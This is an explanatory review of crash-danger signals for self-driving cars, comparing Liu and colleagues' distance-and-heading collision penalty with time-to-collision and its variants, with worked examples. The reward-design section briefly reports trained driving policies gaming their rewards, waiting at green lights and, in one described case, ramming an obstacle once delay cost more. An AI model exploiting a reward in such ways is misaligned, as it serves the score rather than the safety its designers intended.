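# Distance-based collision penalties and time-to-collision as signals of crash danger for autonomous vehicles

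## What a crash-danger signal has to do

A crash-danger signal is a number that a driving system computes many times a second to express how dangerous its current situation is. Engineers use these signals to train self-driving software, trigger warnings and emergency braking, and grade drives afterward. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), which dates from the early 1970s and is the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their current velocity. In 2018, Liu and colleagues at Horizon Robotics proposed another signal, a penalty that depends on how far away other cars are and which way the cars face.

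Two cars are approaching each other on a two-way country road, each at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with 120 metres between them. One is the ego car, whose danger the system has to estimate. Their closing speed is 40 metres per second (144 km/h), so they will draw level in three seconds. If both keep to their lanes, they will pass safely with perhaps a metre and a half between their doors, but if one drifts over the centre line, they will collide head-on. The system has to put a number on the danger three seconds before the cars draw level, one second before, and as they pass. The right numbers depend on what "danger" means, and people use the word for at least four things.

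### Four meanings of danger

Danger can mean the probability of a crash. Traffic researchers often define risk this way, according to *PRISMA* (De Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for estimating that probability in real time. By this definition, the two oncoming cars are in hardly any danger, because nearly all such cars pass each other without crashing. Estimating the probability requires a time window, such as the next ten seconds, and some assumption about how people drive.

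Danger can also mean that a collision is close in time. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) call this imminence and distinguish it from potential severity and from persistence, which is how long a hazard lasts. They do so because an imminent collision calls for a warning or a swerve within the same event, while a hazard that keeps recurring at a junction calls for different signal timing.

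Severity is how bad the crash would be. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines collision risk as expected severity, so each possible collision counts in proportion to both its probability and its harm. Severity in their model depends on the two cars' speeds, the angle between them and which parts of the bodywork meet. The energy that goes into crushing metal rises with the square of the closing speed, so a head-on crash at 40 metres per second involves 64 times as much crushing energy as a bump at 5 metres per second between the same two cars.

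Finally, danger can mean how hard the crash still is to avoid. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at junctions with traffic lights, describes one measure of this, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, which is the least braking that would prevent the collision. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 20 metres per second behind a car travelling at a steady 10. With 40 metres between them, gentle braking of 1.25 metres per second squared is enough. At 10 metres the ego car needs 5, and at 6 metres it needs more than 8, about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, the figure indicates risk only when compared with the braking the car has available. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of scenario testing, most of the studies it covers do not consider whether the driving system could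 have avoided the failure.

A situation can be dangerous in one of these senses but not in another. A car moving towards a wall at walking pace, one metre away, is a second or so from contact and certain to hit it if nothing changes, but the damage would be slight and light braking would prevent it. The oncoming cars on the country road are unlikely to crash, but the worst outcome would be terrible. A single number cannot represent all four meanings without a rule for weighing them against each other, and most measures in use do not combine them. TTC measures nearness in time. A penalty based on distance and heading measures nearness in space, which is not one of the four meanings, though it may correlate with several of them.

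### Measuring danger without waiting for crashes

Crashes are too rare for a count of them to show what is dangerous. De Gelder and colleagues report 6.7 million crashes in the United States in 2018, or about 1.3 for every million kilometres driven. At an average of 50 km/h, with a danger reading ten times a second, that is one crash in roughly 550 million readings. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats this as the root of the safety problem in self-driving, because critical events are so rare and driving situations so varied that both learning and testing have too few examples.

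Traffic engineers use surrogate safety measures, which are quantities computed from ordinary driving that stand in for crash risk. Salah and colleagues describe the hierarchy behind this idea. Interactions are everyday encounters between road users. Conflicts are interactions that approach a collision under some model of how the vehicles move, and near misses are conflicts severe enough, by some threshold on a surrogate measure, to merit closer study. Conflicts are far more frequent than crashes, and researchers have used conflict frequency to predict crash frequency.

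De Gelder and colleagues observe that nobody knows how to establish the true risk of a traffic situation from first principles. This affects every comparison between measures. Although a crash shows that something was wrong, the absence of one is weak evidence that the situation was safe, since a driver may have braked at the last moment or been lucky.

### Rewards, policies and values

The Liu penalty is used in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns by trial and error. At each time step the system is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of the nearby cars. It chooses an action, such as steering or braking, using a rule called its policy. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A penalty is a negative reward. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over a whole drive as large as possible.

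Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. The value function gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a given state under a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here *s* is the present state, π the policy, *r* with subscript *t* the reward *t* steps from now, and 𝔼 the average over possible futures. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100, all other rewards are zero, and the system takes ten steps a second. A crash that is certain to happen in three seconds is thirty steps away. The present state then has a value of about −74 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about −4 with a factor of 0.9. If the chance of that crash is only 50%, both values halve. So the value can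 reflect future danger even when each reward describes only the present moment.

### Why a crash penalty alone is slow

The simplest safety reward is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found it in many driving systems. They point out that it penalizes a low-speed scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and scores a drive full of near-collisions the same as a careful one. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, add the more basic objection that the car has to crash to learn what is dangerous, which rules out learning on real roads.

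Even in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, a crash penalty is hard to learn from. It arrives at the moment of impact, but the mistake may have come five seconds and fifty steps earlier, and the learning method has to work out which step caused the crash. *ScenePilot* (2026) reports this difficulty in a system that estimates future collisions frame by frame. In long stretches without a crash, the estimate for each frame is trained mostly on the estimate for the next, so the early frames get a weak signal and the estimates drift. *ScenePilot* adds a term that gives feedback at every step without changing the underlying objective. Crash penalties also become scarcer as the policy improves, because it crashes less often.

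How much this matters in practice is less certain than the argument suggests. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) used two different rewards to train the same kind of agent to follow a lane in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. When the agent received a point only for finishing a route without a collision, it succeeded on none of its training routes and 1.2% of new ones. When it received feedback at every step on lane position, heading, speed and progress, it succeeded on 70% and 40%, respectively. However, the sparse reward gave the agent no guidance along the way, not even for moving forward, and there was no other traffic on the road. The experiment is therefore evidence about sparse rewards in general, but only weak evidence about sparse crash penalties.

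*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards a policy for each bit of route completed and ends the drive on any collision, with a small extra penalty, so crashing is all-or-nothing. The paper compares this design with a popular reward that adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. It uses CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. When each learning update drew on 256 samples, the simple reward scored 21 and the popular one 34. At 1,024 samples, the simple reward scored 38 and the popular one 2, because the policy trained on the popular reward got stuck not driving at all on many routes. With 300 million samples in total, the simple reward reached 64. A policy can therefore learn to avoid crashes without a graded risk term if it gets enough experience. The case for adding one is mainly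 that it could make training faster and cheaper.

Designers still add a continuous risk term. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend using a collision penalty together with a continuous term for risky driving. *How to Brake?* (2025), a paper on emergency braking, uses a reward that consists roughly of a penalty proportional to the relative speed at impact and a risk term that combines TTC with distance at every step.

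### Three jobs for one number

The same formula can serve as a training reward, a live warning, or a score after the event. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of danger measures, separates these uses and several others because they have different requirements.

A training reward needs a value at every step, and a simulator can calculate it from exact positions and speeds that no real sensor provides. The reward also has to match actual safety closely, because millions of trials push the policy towards whatever raises the total reward, and any mismatch will eventually show up in how the car drives.

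A live warning does not face that pressure, but it has to work from noisy sensors and arrive in time. *HERMES* notes that small errors in position can substantially change TTC and the required braking rate. Some measures are available too late for a warning. Post-encroachment time, for example, is the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it, so, as Salah and colleagues point out, its value is known only once the second road user has arrived. *PRISA* (2026), which describes a laser-sensing system for junctions, similarly notes that measures tied to observed states limit the lead time to intervene.

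A score computed after the fact can use the whole recording, including the outcome. Many false alarms are acceptable if the score is used to pick out clips for a person to review, but not if a car brakes hard on each one.

### Counting the mistakes

We can judge how well a signal warns of crashes by setting a threshold and counting every reading beyond it as an alarm. An alarm is false if no crash follows, and a miss is a crash that no alarm preceded. Here are invented counts for 1,000 recorded encounters, 20 of which ended in a crash.

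| | Crash followed | No crash followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 64 |
| No alarm | 4 | 916 |

Recall is the share of crashes that the signal caught, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a crash, here 16 of 80, or 20%. Moving the threshold generally raises one and lowers the other. A more easily triggered alarm might catch 19 of the 20 crashes but also go off falsely 300 times, which would raise recall to 95% and lower precision to 6%.

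Precision depends heavily on how common crashes are in the data. The signal in the table gave a false alarm in 6.5% of the harmless encounters. With the same error rates on a road where 20 encounters in a million end in a crash, it would catch 16 of the crashes but raise about 65,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in roughly 4,100 would come before a crash. Researchers often test on datasets with a far higher share of crashes than any real road has, so precision in those tests does not predict precision on the road. Recall in those tests is a better guide, provided the crashes are of a similar kind.

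The table also counts an alarm as false if the ego car was about to hit a cyclist but the driver swerved in time, although most people would say the alarm was right. Counts like these measure how well a signal predicts crashes given that drivers react, which is a little different from how well it detects danger.

Lead time is how long before a crash the signal first crosses its threshold. A faster car needs more of it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared takes 2.5 seconds to stop. An alarm that leaves it one second of braking before it hits a stationary obstacle lets it slow by 8 metres per second, which makes the crash milder but doesn't prevent it. A long lead time doesn't show that a signal is useful, even when combined with perfect recall, because an alarm that never switches off has both.

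One measure is better than another if, at a comparable threshold, it produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms and still leaves enough time to act. A training reward must also lead to good behaviour when optimised, which counts of misses and false alarms cannot show. A signal could detect every recorded crash in time and still, as a reward, train a car never to pull away from the kerb. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications and found that at least 13 rewarded habits that tend to go with good driving, such as keeping farther from other vehicles, instead of the outcomes that matter. They warn that this can speed up learning but lower the best performance the policy can reach. Jaeger and colleagues saw cars wait at green lights because the reward had favoured standing still at red ones. Abouelazm and colleagues describe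 a car stuck behind an obstacle that loses a little reward for every moment of delay, until ramming the obstacle would lose less reward than continuing to wait.

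## The distance-and-heading penalty

The penalty comes from *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2018), which proposes several ways to speed up learning for a car that has to decide when to change lanes. The penalty is one part of the reward, explained in three equations and a few sentences, and is not among the paper's listed contributions.

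### The system it served

The driving system had four layers. A routing module used a map to suggest lanes leading to the destination. A decision module chose manoeuvres, such as keeping or changing lanes. A planning module turned each choice into a path, and a control module turned the path into commands for the car. Only the decision module learned, while the planner followed hand-written rules, controlled the car's speed and had some built-in protection against collisions.

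The decision module was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted sum of future rewards for each available action, assuming the car takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The car takes the action with the highest estimate. The network's input was a tilted top-down picture of the surroundings, with the three latest time steps stacked so that it could detect motion. The network interacted with the simulator twice a second, and the discount factor was 0.9.

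Each decision lasted for several steps. Game-playing systems often repeat an action for a few frames to speed up learning, but repeating "switch right" after a car has crossed the lane marking tells it to move over another lane. Liu and colleagues instead had the network issue each command once while the planner carried it out. The reward for the decision was the average over those steps, which dilutes a brief penalty, so 0.4 in one step out of four counts as 0.1.

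This division of labour matters when judging the collision term, because the learned part could not brake but could put the car in the wrong lane. The simulated roads carried two-way traffic, and overtaking a slow car on a road with one lane each way meant driving in the oncoming lane. A head-on crash was therefore among the worst outcomes the learned part could cause by itself. This is probably why the penalty concentrates on head-on encounters, though Liu and colleagues do not give this reason.

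### The rest of the reward

At each step the system multiplied six quantities by fixed weights and added up the results.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | Distance-and-heading penalty | −1.0 |
| Traffic light | Entering a junction on red | −1.0 |
| Dangerous lane | Time spent in a cycle lane or the opposite lane | −0.2 (cycle), −0.4 (opposite) |
| Speed | Speed along the lane | +0.1 |
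| Lane switching | Each switch to an adjacent lane | −0.4 |
| Step cost | Each time step | −0.1 |

Liu and colleagues give no reward for arriving. They argue that penalties for everything that prevents arrival serve the same purpose sooner, and that a large reward at the end would widen the range of values the network has to learn. They also leave out any penalty for driving close behind another car, because such terms can conflict with each other and with the goal of reaching the destination.

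They class the collision term as a "constraint violation alert", a signal that a careful driver should rarely trigger, so they wanted it to stay near zero in ordinary traffic even though the formula is continuous. The dense risk terms that Abouelazm and colleagues recommend are instead meant to give the car feedback during everyday driving.

The dangerous-lane term matters more in ordinary driving. It depends on a counter, *x*, of the steps the car has spent in the lane, and equals 0.1*x* + 0.9 once *x* exceeds 1, up to a cap. After scaling, the penalty is 0.44 for the second step in the opposite lane and 0.8 for the eleventh, whether or not there is oncoming traffic. The term is meant to allow short overtaking manoeuvres but discourage long stays in the lane.

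Besides adding a penalty, a collision risk above 1.0 ended the episode, and the paper's list of ending conditions includes no separate test for contact between vehicles. Ending the episode may have reduced a car's total reward more than the penalty did. The cars in the tests averaged a speed of about 6, presumably in metres per second. If the speed term uses the same unit, undisturbed driving earns about 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car that crosses the threshold loses future rewards worth roughly 4.5, compared with a penalty of just over 1.

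### The distance factor

The collision term adds up a risk for each other car *i* in a region around the ego car:

$$r_c = \sum_i r_u^i \, r_d^i$$

The first factor, *r* with subscript *u*, is the distance factor, and the second, with subscript *d*, is the direction factor. Their product is positive, and the weight of −1.0 turns it into a penalty. The distance factor is

$$r_u(d) = e^{-d + d_0}$$

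where *d* is the distance between the two cars and *d*₀ is a constant. It is isotropic, so a car behind counts as much as a car ahead at the same distance. Liu and colleagues call *d*₀ a normalizing distance but do not give its value. Nor do they give the unit of distance, or whether *d* runs between the cars' centres or between their bumpers.

The constant sets the distance at which the factor equals 1. It has no effect on how quickly the factor falls, because the expression equals $e^{d_0} \cdot e^{-d}$, so a larger *d*₀ multiplies the factor by the same amount at every distance. The rate of decay depends entirely on the unit. With distances in metres, the factor shrinks by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, for every metre. To make the rate adjustable, we can add a length scale *L*:

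$$r_u(d) = e^{-(d - d_0)/L}$$

The published formula is the case where *L* is one unit of distance. If the software measured distance in tens of metres, *L* would be 10 metres, and the penalty would behave very differently.

| Distance | Factor with *L* = 1 m | Factor with *L* = 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m inside *d*₀ | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| At *d*₀ | 1 | 1 |
| 1 m beyond | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 2 m beyond | 0.14 | 0.82 |
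| 5 m beyond | 0.0067 | 0.61 |
| 10 m beyond | 0.000045 | 0.37 |
| 20 m beyond | 0.000000002 | 0.14 |
| 50 m beyond | practically zero | 0.0067 |

With a one-metre scale, the penalty for a car straight ahead and facing the ego car drops below the routine step cost of 0.1 only 2.3 metres beyond *d*₀, compared with 23 metres for a ten-metre scale. Two cars driving towards each other, each at 6 metres per second, get 6 metres closer in a half-second step, so with the short scale the penalty could jump from 0.0025 to 1 in one step. A penalty that rises so abruptly is hardly distinguishable from a fixed penalty for crashing. With the short scale, the 0.44 penalty for the second step in the opposite lane would also exceed the collision penalty until the oncoming car was less than a metre beyond *d*₀.

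The value of *d*₀ matters because it affects when an episode ends. If there is only one other car and it points straight at the ego car, the risk exceeds 1 exactly when the distance is less than *d*₀, so *d*₀ is in effect the distance at which the system declares a head-on crash. If the software measured distance between the cars' centres, a *d*₀ of about 4.5 metres, the length of an ordinary car, would make the system declare the crash when the cars touch.

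An older model of how people walk in crowds has the same shape and makes both constants explicit. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, describe each pedestrian as pushed away from others by a force proportional to

$$e^{(R_\alpha + R_\beta - d)/B}$$

where the two *R*s are roughly the pedestrians' radii, so the exponent is zero when the bodies touch, and *B* is the length scale. Their sum plays the part of *d*₀. The force also has a heading factor, which makes people react more strongly to what is in front of them. Liu and colleagues do not cite this model, and it describes behaviour, whereas their penalty is meant to express danger. Still, it gives some idea of what a length scale ought to look like.

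Johansson and colleagues fitted their pedestrian model to video of people walking in Budapest and Stuttgart. In the version that depends only on distance and the walker's own heading, *B* was 1.65 metres, give or take a metre. When they estimated the force at each distance without assuming a formula, an exponential fitted the results well. A person walking at an ordinary speed of 1.34 metres per second covers 1.65 metres in about 1.2 seconds. A car at 10 metres per second covers 12 metres in that time. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that a scale of one metre suits pedestrians and that something like ten metres would suit cars better.

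A longer scale also makes the sum over cars matter more. Suppose a queue of oncoming cars stands directly ahead, the first at *d*₀ and the others spaced 10 metres apart behind it, all with a direction factor of 1. Only the first car counts with a one-metre scale, but a ten-metre scale brings the total for a long queue to about 1.58, although the cars at the back pose little danger of their own.

### The direction factor

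The direction factor multiplies two numbers, one for each car's heading:

$$r_d = \mathrm{rcos}(\theta - \theta_{\text{ego}}) \cdot \mathrm{rcos}(\theta - \theta_{\text{target}})$$

The two subscripted angles are the directions in which the ego car and the other car face, and θ is the direction of the line connecting them. The function rcos is a raised cosine, a smooth bump that is highest when the angle is zero. Liu and colleagues do not write it out. A standard form, scaled to peak at 1, is

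$$\mathrm{rcos}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \cos\left(\frac{\pi x}{s}\right)\right] \quad \text{for } |x| \le s, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where *s* is the half-width of the band, the angle at which the bump reaches zero.

Liu and colleagues say the two factors together should give high risk only when the two cars are about to drive head-to-head into each other, and relatively low risk otherwise, for example when they drive closely side by side. The printed formula does not do this if θ is the same direction in both places. Suppose the ego car faces north and the other car is straight ahead of it, so θ also points north. If the other car faces north too, both angles are zero and the direction factor is 1, its highest value. If the other car faces south, towards the ego car, the second angle is 180 degrees and the factor is 0. The formula would therefore penalize the ego car for following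 another car but not for heading straight at one. Plain cosines would be worse because they give +1 for following and −1 for head-on, and the negative weight would turn the penalty for an imminent head-on crash into a bonus.

Measuring the second angle from the other car back to the ego car solves the problem:

$$r_d = \mathrm{rcos}(\theta - \theta_{\text{ego}}) \cdot \mathrm{rcos}(\theta + 180^\circ - \theta_{\text{target}})$$

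Now θ points from the ego car to the other car, and each bump is highest when one car faces the other. The direction factor is 1 when the cars are head-on and 0 when one follows the other, as Liu and colleagues intended. From here on, "direction factor" means this corrected version. Liu and colleagues may have meant this version all along and simplified the notation, but we can't tell from the paper whether their software used it. The pedestrian paper contains a similar slip. Taken literally, its printed angle would make people react most to those behind them, which is the opposite of what its text describes.

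The direction factor depends heavily on the width of the band, which Liu and colleagues describe only as narrow. The table gives the factor for several arrangements and three possible half-widths. The last half-width, 180 degrees, is not narrow but is included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Angle off each car's heading | *s* = 30° | *s* = 90° | *s* = 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, exactly aligned | 0° and 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
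| Oncoming car 10 m ahead, 3.5 m to the side | 19° and 19° | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Crossing paths at right angles, equally far from the crossing point | 45° and 45° | 0 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Side by side, same direction | 90° and 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ego car behind another car | 0° and 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A narrow band keeps ordinary oncoming traffic from triggering the penalty. If two cars pass with their centres 3.5 metres apart sideways, a half-width of 30 degrees removes the oncoming car from the sum once it is within 7 metres, while a half-width of 10 degrees removes it at about 20 metres. But a band that is too narrow can leave a real crash unpenalised. If two cars, each 4.5 metres long, collide head-on with their centres one metre out of line, each lies about 12.5 degrees off the other's heading at contact. The direction factor is then zero with a half-width of 10 degrees and 0.39 with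 a half-width of 30 degrees.

The band also limits how large the length scale can be. With *d*₀ at 4.5 metres and a half-width of 30 degrees, an oncoming car that stays in its own lane adds almost no penalty if the scale is one metre. If the scale is ten metres, the penalty peaks at about an eighth, slightly more than the step cost, when the car is some 17 metres away. Every passing car would then add a small background penalty of the kind Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

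The zeros in the last row of the table are harder to defend. If the ego car drives into the back of a stationary car, the direction factor stays at 0 all the way to impact, however wide the band. The formula gives no penalty, and collision risk does not end the episode. A sideswipe during a lane change also scores zero unless the band is very wide, even though the network's task was to decide on lane changes. The sum leaves out pedestrians and walls. The rule-based planner may have prevented many of these crashes, in which case the omissions did little harm in this system, but they would be serious in a system where the learned part also controls the brakes.

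### No speed in the formula

The penalty depends on one distance and three angles, but not on either car's speed or their closing speed. With a one-metre scale, two cars nose to nose and one metre beyond *d*₀ have a risk of 0.37 whether they are parked, closing at 40 metres per second or reversing away from each other.

Headings carry some information about motion because cars usually move the way they face. Two cars that face each other are normally getting closer, and the direction factor is high for them. In most traffic, the penalty therefore reflects whether two cars are approaching or moving apart, but not how fast they are approaching. Abouelazm and colleagues consider time-to-collision a better fit than distance for driving rewards because other vehicles move.

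An exponential penalty can account for speed. Johansson and colleagues compared several versions of their pedestrian force and pointed out that the distance-only version predicts the same reaction from someone strolling towards a wall as from someone hurrying towards it. In another version, they replaced the distance with an effective distance that depends on relative velocity. A faster approach shortens the effective distance, which makes the force stronger. For someone 5 metres from a wall who walks one metre during the model's time interval, the effective distance is about 4.5 metres when walking straight towards the wall and about 5.5 metres when walking straight away from it.

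They tested each version by simulating 1.5 seconds of a pedestrian's movement and comparing the end point with the video. The typical error, as a share of the distance walked, was 0.66 with no interaction between people, 0.60 with the distance-only force and 0.39 with the force based on relative velocity. They conclude that adding speed does not improve the predictions much, although their own figures show that it does. They used the distance-only version for their large simulations, partly because it is quicker to compute. Predicting where people walk is a different task from measuring danger, so these results are only indirect evidence that leaving speed out weakens the car penalty.

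Liu and colleagues deliberately left out TTC because they think it tends to exaggerate risk, and they wanted a penalty that rises only when a crash is about to happen. They relied on the learned value function to account for risks further ahead. Horizon Robotics researchers have since co-written papers that use other collision terms. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalized collisions only when the ego car's outline overlapped an obstacle, and *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) based its safety reward on TTC.

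### What the experiments varied

Liu and colleagues trained and tested their system on 20 simulated routes, each made of two stretches of road joined by a junction, with 32 other vehicles. They trained each configuration ten times from scratch, for 250,000 steps, or about 35 hours of simulated driving, and tested it on 100 fixed episodes. The figures below are medians over the ten runs. Success means completing the route, so a failure could be a collision, a wrong lane at the junction or 40 seconds at a standstill.

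| Configuration | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 8.0% | 4.85 |
| Hand-written rules | 79.0% | 5.11 |
| Learned, a new decision at every step | 29.5% | 3.49 |
| Learned, repeating each action | 84.0% | 5.64 |
| Learned, proposed reward and action skipping | 83.0% | 5.97 |
| The same, plus a reward of ±1 for the outcome | 82.5% | 5.80 |
| The same, with a constant dangerous-lane penalty of 1.0 | 82.0% | 5.50 |
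| The same, with a constant dangerous-lane penalty of 0.1 | 29.5% | 4.17 |
| The same, plus a penalty for leaving the suggested lane | 85.5% | 5.52 |
| Proposed reward, plus rules against risky lane changes | 90.0% | 5.88 |
| The same rules, with skipping that varies by action | 90.5% | 6.11 |

Liu and colleagues varied the skipping scheme, the goal rewards, the lane penalty and the rules that block certain actions, but kept the same collision term with the same weight in all twelve learned configurations. They never removed the term, changed its length scale or band width, or replaced it with TTC, so the experiments cannot show whether it works better than TTC, or even better than a fixed penalty for crashing. Many of the reported differences are also small, such as 83.0% versus 82.5% of episodes, and they give no measure of how much the ten runs differed.

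When Liu and colleagues replaced the growing lane penalty with a constant 0.1, success fell to 29.5%, even though the collision term kept its full weight. They explain that with a weak lane penalty, the network learns the danger of the penalized lanes only slowly, from sparse collisions. If so, the collision term gave little advance warning of oncoming traffic, as we would expect from a penalty with a very short length scale. But average speed also fell sharply, so many of the failures may have been cars stuck in dead-end lanes.

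The paper also compares two sets of rules that block actions during testing. The first stopped the car from switching lanes when it was moving slowly in the suggested lane, and the success rate was 84.5%. The second also kept the car out of the opposite lane and the cycle lane, and the success rate rose to 90.0%. The added ban therefore removed about a third of the failures that remained after training with the collision penalty. The paper does not break the failures down by cause, so it is unclear how many were the head-on crashes that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

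## Time-to-collision and its variants

Hayward (1972) wanted an objective way to identify near misses. In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, presented at a Highway Research Board meeting in Washington, Hayward proposed time-to-collision as the unit for rating how dangerous a traffic event was. Liu and colleagues decided against the measure in 2018.

*Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (Davis, Hourdos and Xiong) reports that Hayward plotted TTC against time during an encounter and showed that it falls to a minimum, then rises once someone brakes or swerves. Hayward used the minimum to measure how close the encounter came to a crash. Swedish researchers later used the TTC at the moment a road user began evasive action, and counted a conflict as serious if that TTC was below 1.5 seconds. They estimated only about one crash for every 100,000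 serious conflicts.

### Along one lane

For an ego car following another car in the same lane, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{lead}}} & \text{if } v_{\text{ego}} > v_{\text{lead}} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gap is the distance from the ego car's front bumper to the other car's rear bumper. If the ego car is travelling at 20 metres per second behind a car travelling at 10 metres per second, its TTC is 4 seconds at a gap of 40 metres and 1 second at a gap of 10 metres. If the gap is steady or growing, TTC is infinite, however small the gap.

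TTC is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present velocity. They rarely do, because most drivers who close in on a slower car brake, so TTC is not a forecast. While both velocities stay constant, TTC falls by one second per second.

The assumption makes TTC too long when the car in front is braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the front car starts to brake at 4 metres per second squared. One second later the gap is 18 metres and the closing speed is 4 metres per second, so TTC is 4.5 seconds. But if the front car keeps braking and the ego car does nothing, they will touch in 2.2 seconds. Modified TTC gives this second figure. It solves

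$$\text{gap} = \Delta v \, t + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \, t^2$$

for the first positive *t*, where Δ*v* is the closing speed and Δ*a* is the rate at which the closing speed grows. Salah and colleagues recommend it for stop-and-go traffic. The drawback is that the ego car has to estimate the other car's acceleration, usually from successive speed readings, which are noisy, and smoothing out the noise takes time.

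*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), an online catalogue of danger measures, describes a more cautious variant called worst-case TTC. It is the earliest time at which two road users could collide, taken over all the paths both could follow rather than a single prediction. According to the catalogue, it catches nearly every dangerous scene but is poor at ruling out harmless ones.

### On the road plane

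At a junction there is no shared lane along which to measure a gap. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition that covers this case. TTC is the time until the two vehicles' outlines first overlap, as predicted by some model of their motion, or infinite if they never do. The one-lane formula is the special case in which the outlines are segments of a line and the speeds are constant. The definition also applies to a car and a kerb or barrier.

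The calculation is short if both cars have constant velocities. Let **p** be the position of the other car's centre relative to the ego car's centre, and **w** the other car's velocity minus the ego car's velocity. After *t* seconds the relative position is **p** + *t***w**, so we can treat the ego car as stationary and the other car as moving in a straight line.

Two-dimensional TTC takes the cars' outlines into account. Suppose the ego car is driving north at 15 metres per second, and another car, 30 metres north and 30 metres east of it, is driving west towards its path. Both cars are 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide. Because they are at right angles, their outlines overlap in the north–south direction when their centres are less than 3.25 metres apart in that direction, which is half of one car's length plus half of the other's width. The same limit applies in the east–west direction.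 Each condition holds during a window of time, and the cars are in contact only when both hold. The two-dimensional TTC is the first moment that lies in both windows.

The north–south window runs from 1.78 to 2.22 seconds from now, whatever the other car's speed. The east–west window depends on that speed.

| Other car's speed | East–west window | Two-dimensional TTC | Closest distance between centres | Centre distance ÷ closing speed |
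|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.68–3.33 s | Infinite | 8.3 m | 2.40 s |
| 12.5 m/s | 2.14–2.66 s | 2.14 s | 3.8 m | 2.18 s |
| 15 m/s | 1.78–2.22 s | 1.78 s | 0 m | 2.00 s |
| 20 m/s | 1.34–1.66 s | Infinite | 6.0 m | 1.71 s |

At 10 metres per second, the other car arrives after the ego car has gone through, and at 20 it clears the crossing point just before the ego car gets there. The cars collide if the other car's speed is between about 12.1 and 18.6 metres per second. TTC jumps at the edges of that range, from 2.2 seconds to infinity at the lower edge, so a small error in the measured speed can make a predicted crash appear or disappear. The same method works for cars at other angles, but it has to check four directions, those of two adjacent sides of each rectangle.

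Some designers replace the rectangles with a simpler shape. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw an ellipse around the ego car that covers every position of the other car's centre at which the two cars would touch. TTC is the time until the other car's centre reaches the ellipse, which can be found by solving one quadratic equation. It is zero if the centre is already inside and infinite if its path misses the ellipse. The ellipse also covers some positions where the cars would not touch. For two cars of the size above driving parallel to each other, it extends 2.8 metres to each side of the ego car's centre, but the cars touch only if the sideways distance between their centres is 2 metres or less. Two cars that would pass with half a metre to spare therefore count as colliding.

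Li and colleagues compared one-dimensional TTC with a version that tracks the vehicles in three dimensions. The one-dimensional values could be off by 300% when TTC was above 1.5 seconds and by about 20% when it was below. Short readings are therefore more reliable, but a 20% error can still put a car on the wrong side of a 1.5-second threshold.

### The centre-distance shortcut

Many programs skip the outlines and divide the distance between the two cars by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. This is tempting because radar measures both quantities directly. Davis and colleagues cite an American study from 2006 that defined TTC in this way. For one car following another in a lane, the result is the ordinary TTC, apart from the cars' lengths. Anywhere else it is a different measure. In the notation above it equals

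$$\frac{|\mathbf{p}|}{\text{closing speed}} = \frac{|\mathbf{p}|^2}{-\,\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{w}}$$

and nothing in it depends on whether the cars' paths bring them to the same place at the same time. In the last column of the table, it shrinks smoothly from 2.4 to 1.7 seconds as the other car's speed rises, with no sign that the cars hit each other at the two middle speeds and miss at the other two.

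The shortcut is close to the time to closest encounter, another quantity in Westhofen's catalogue. At 10 metres per second, the cars in the example are closest after 2.31 seconds, and the shortcut gives 2.40. The catalogue pairs the time to closest encounter with the distance of closest encounter, which here is 8.3 metres between centres. The shortcut leaves out this distance, and the catalogue rates the time alone as low in validity because a closest encounter need not be dangerous.

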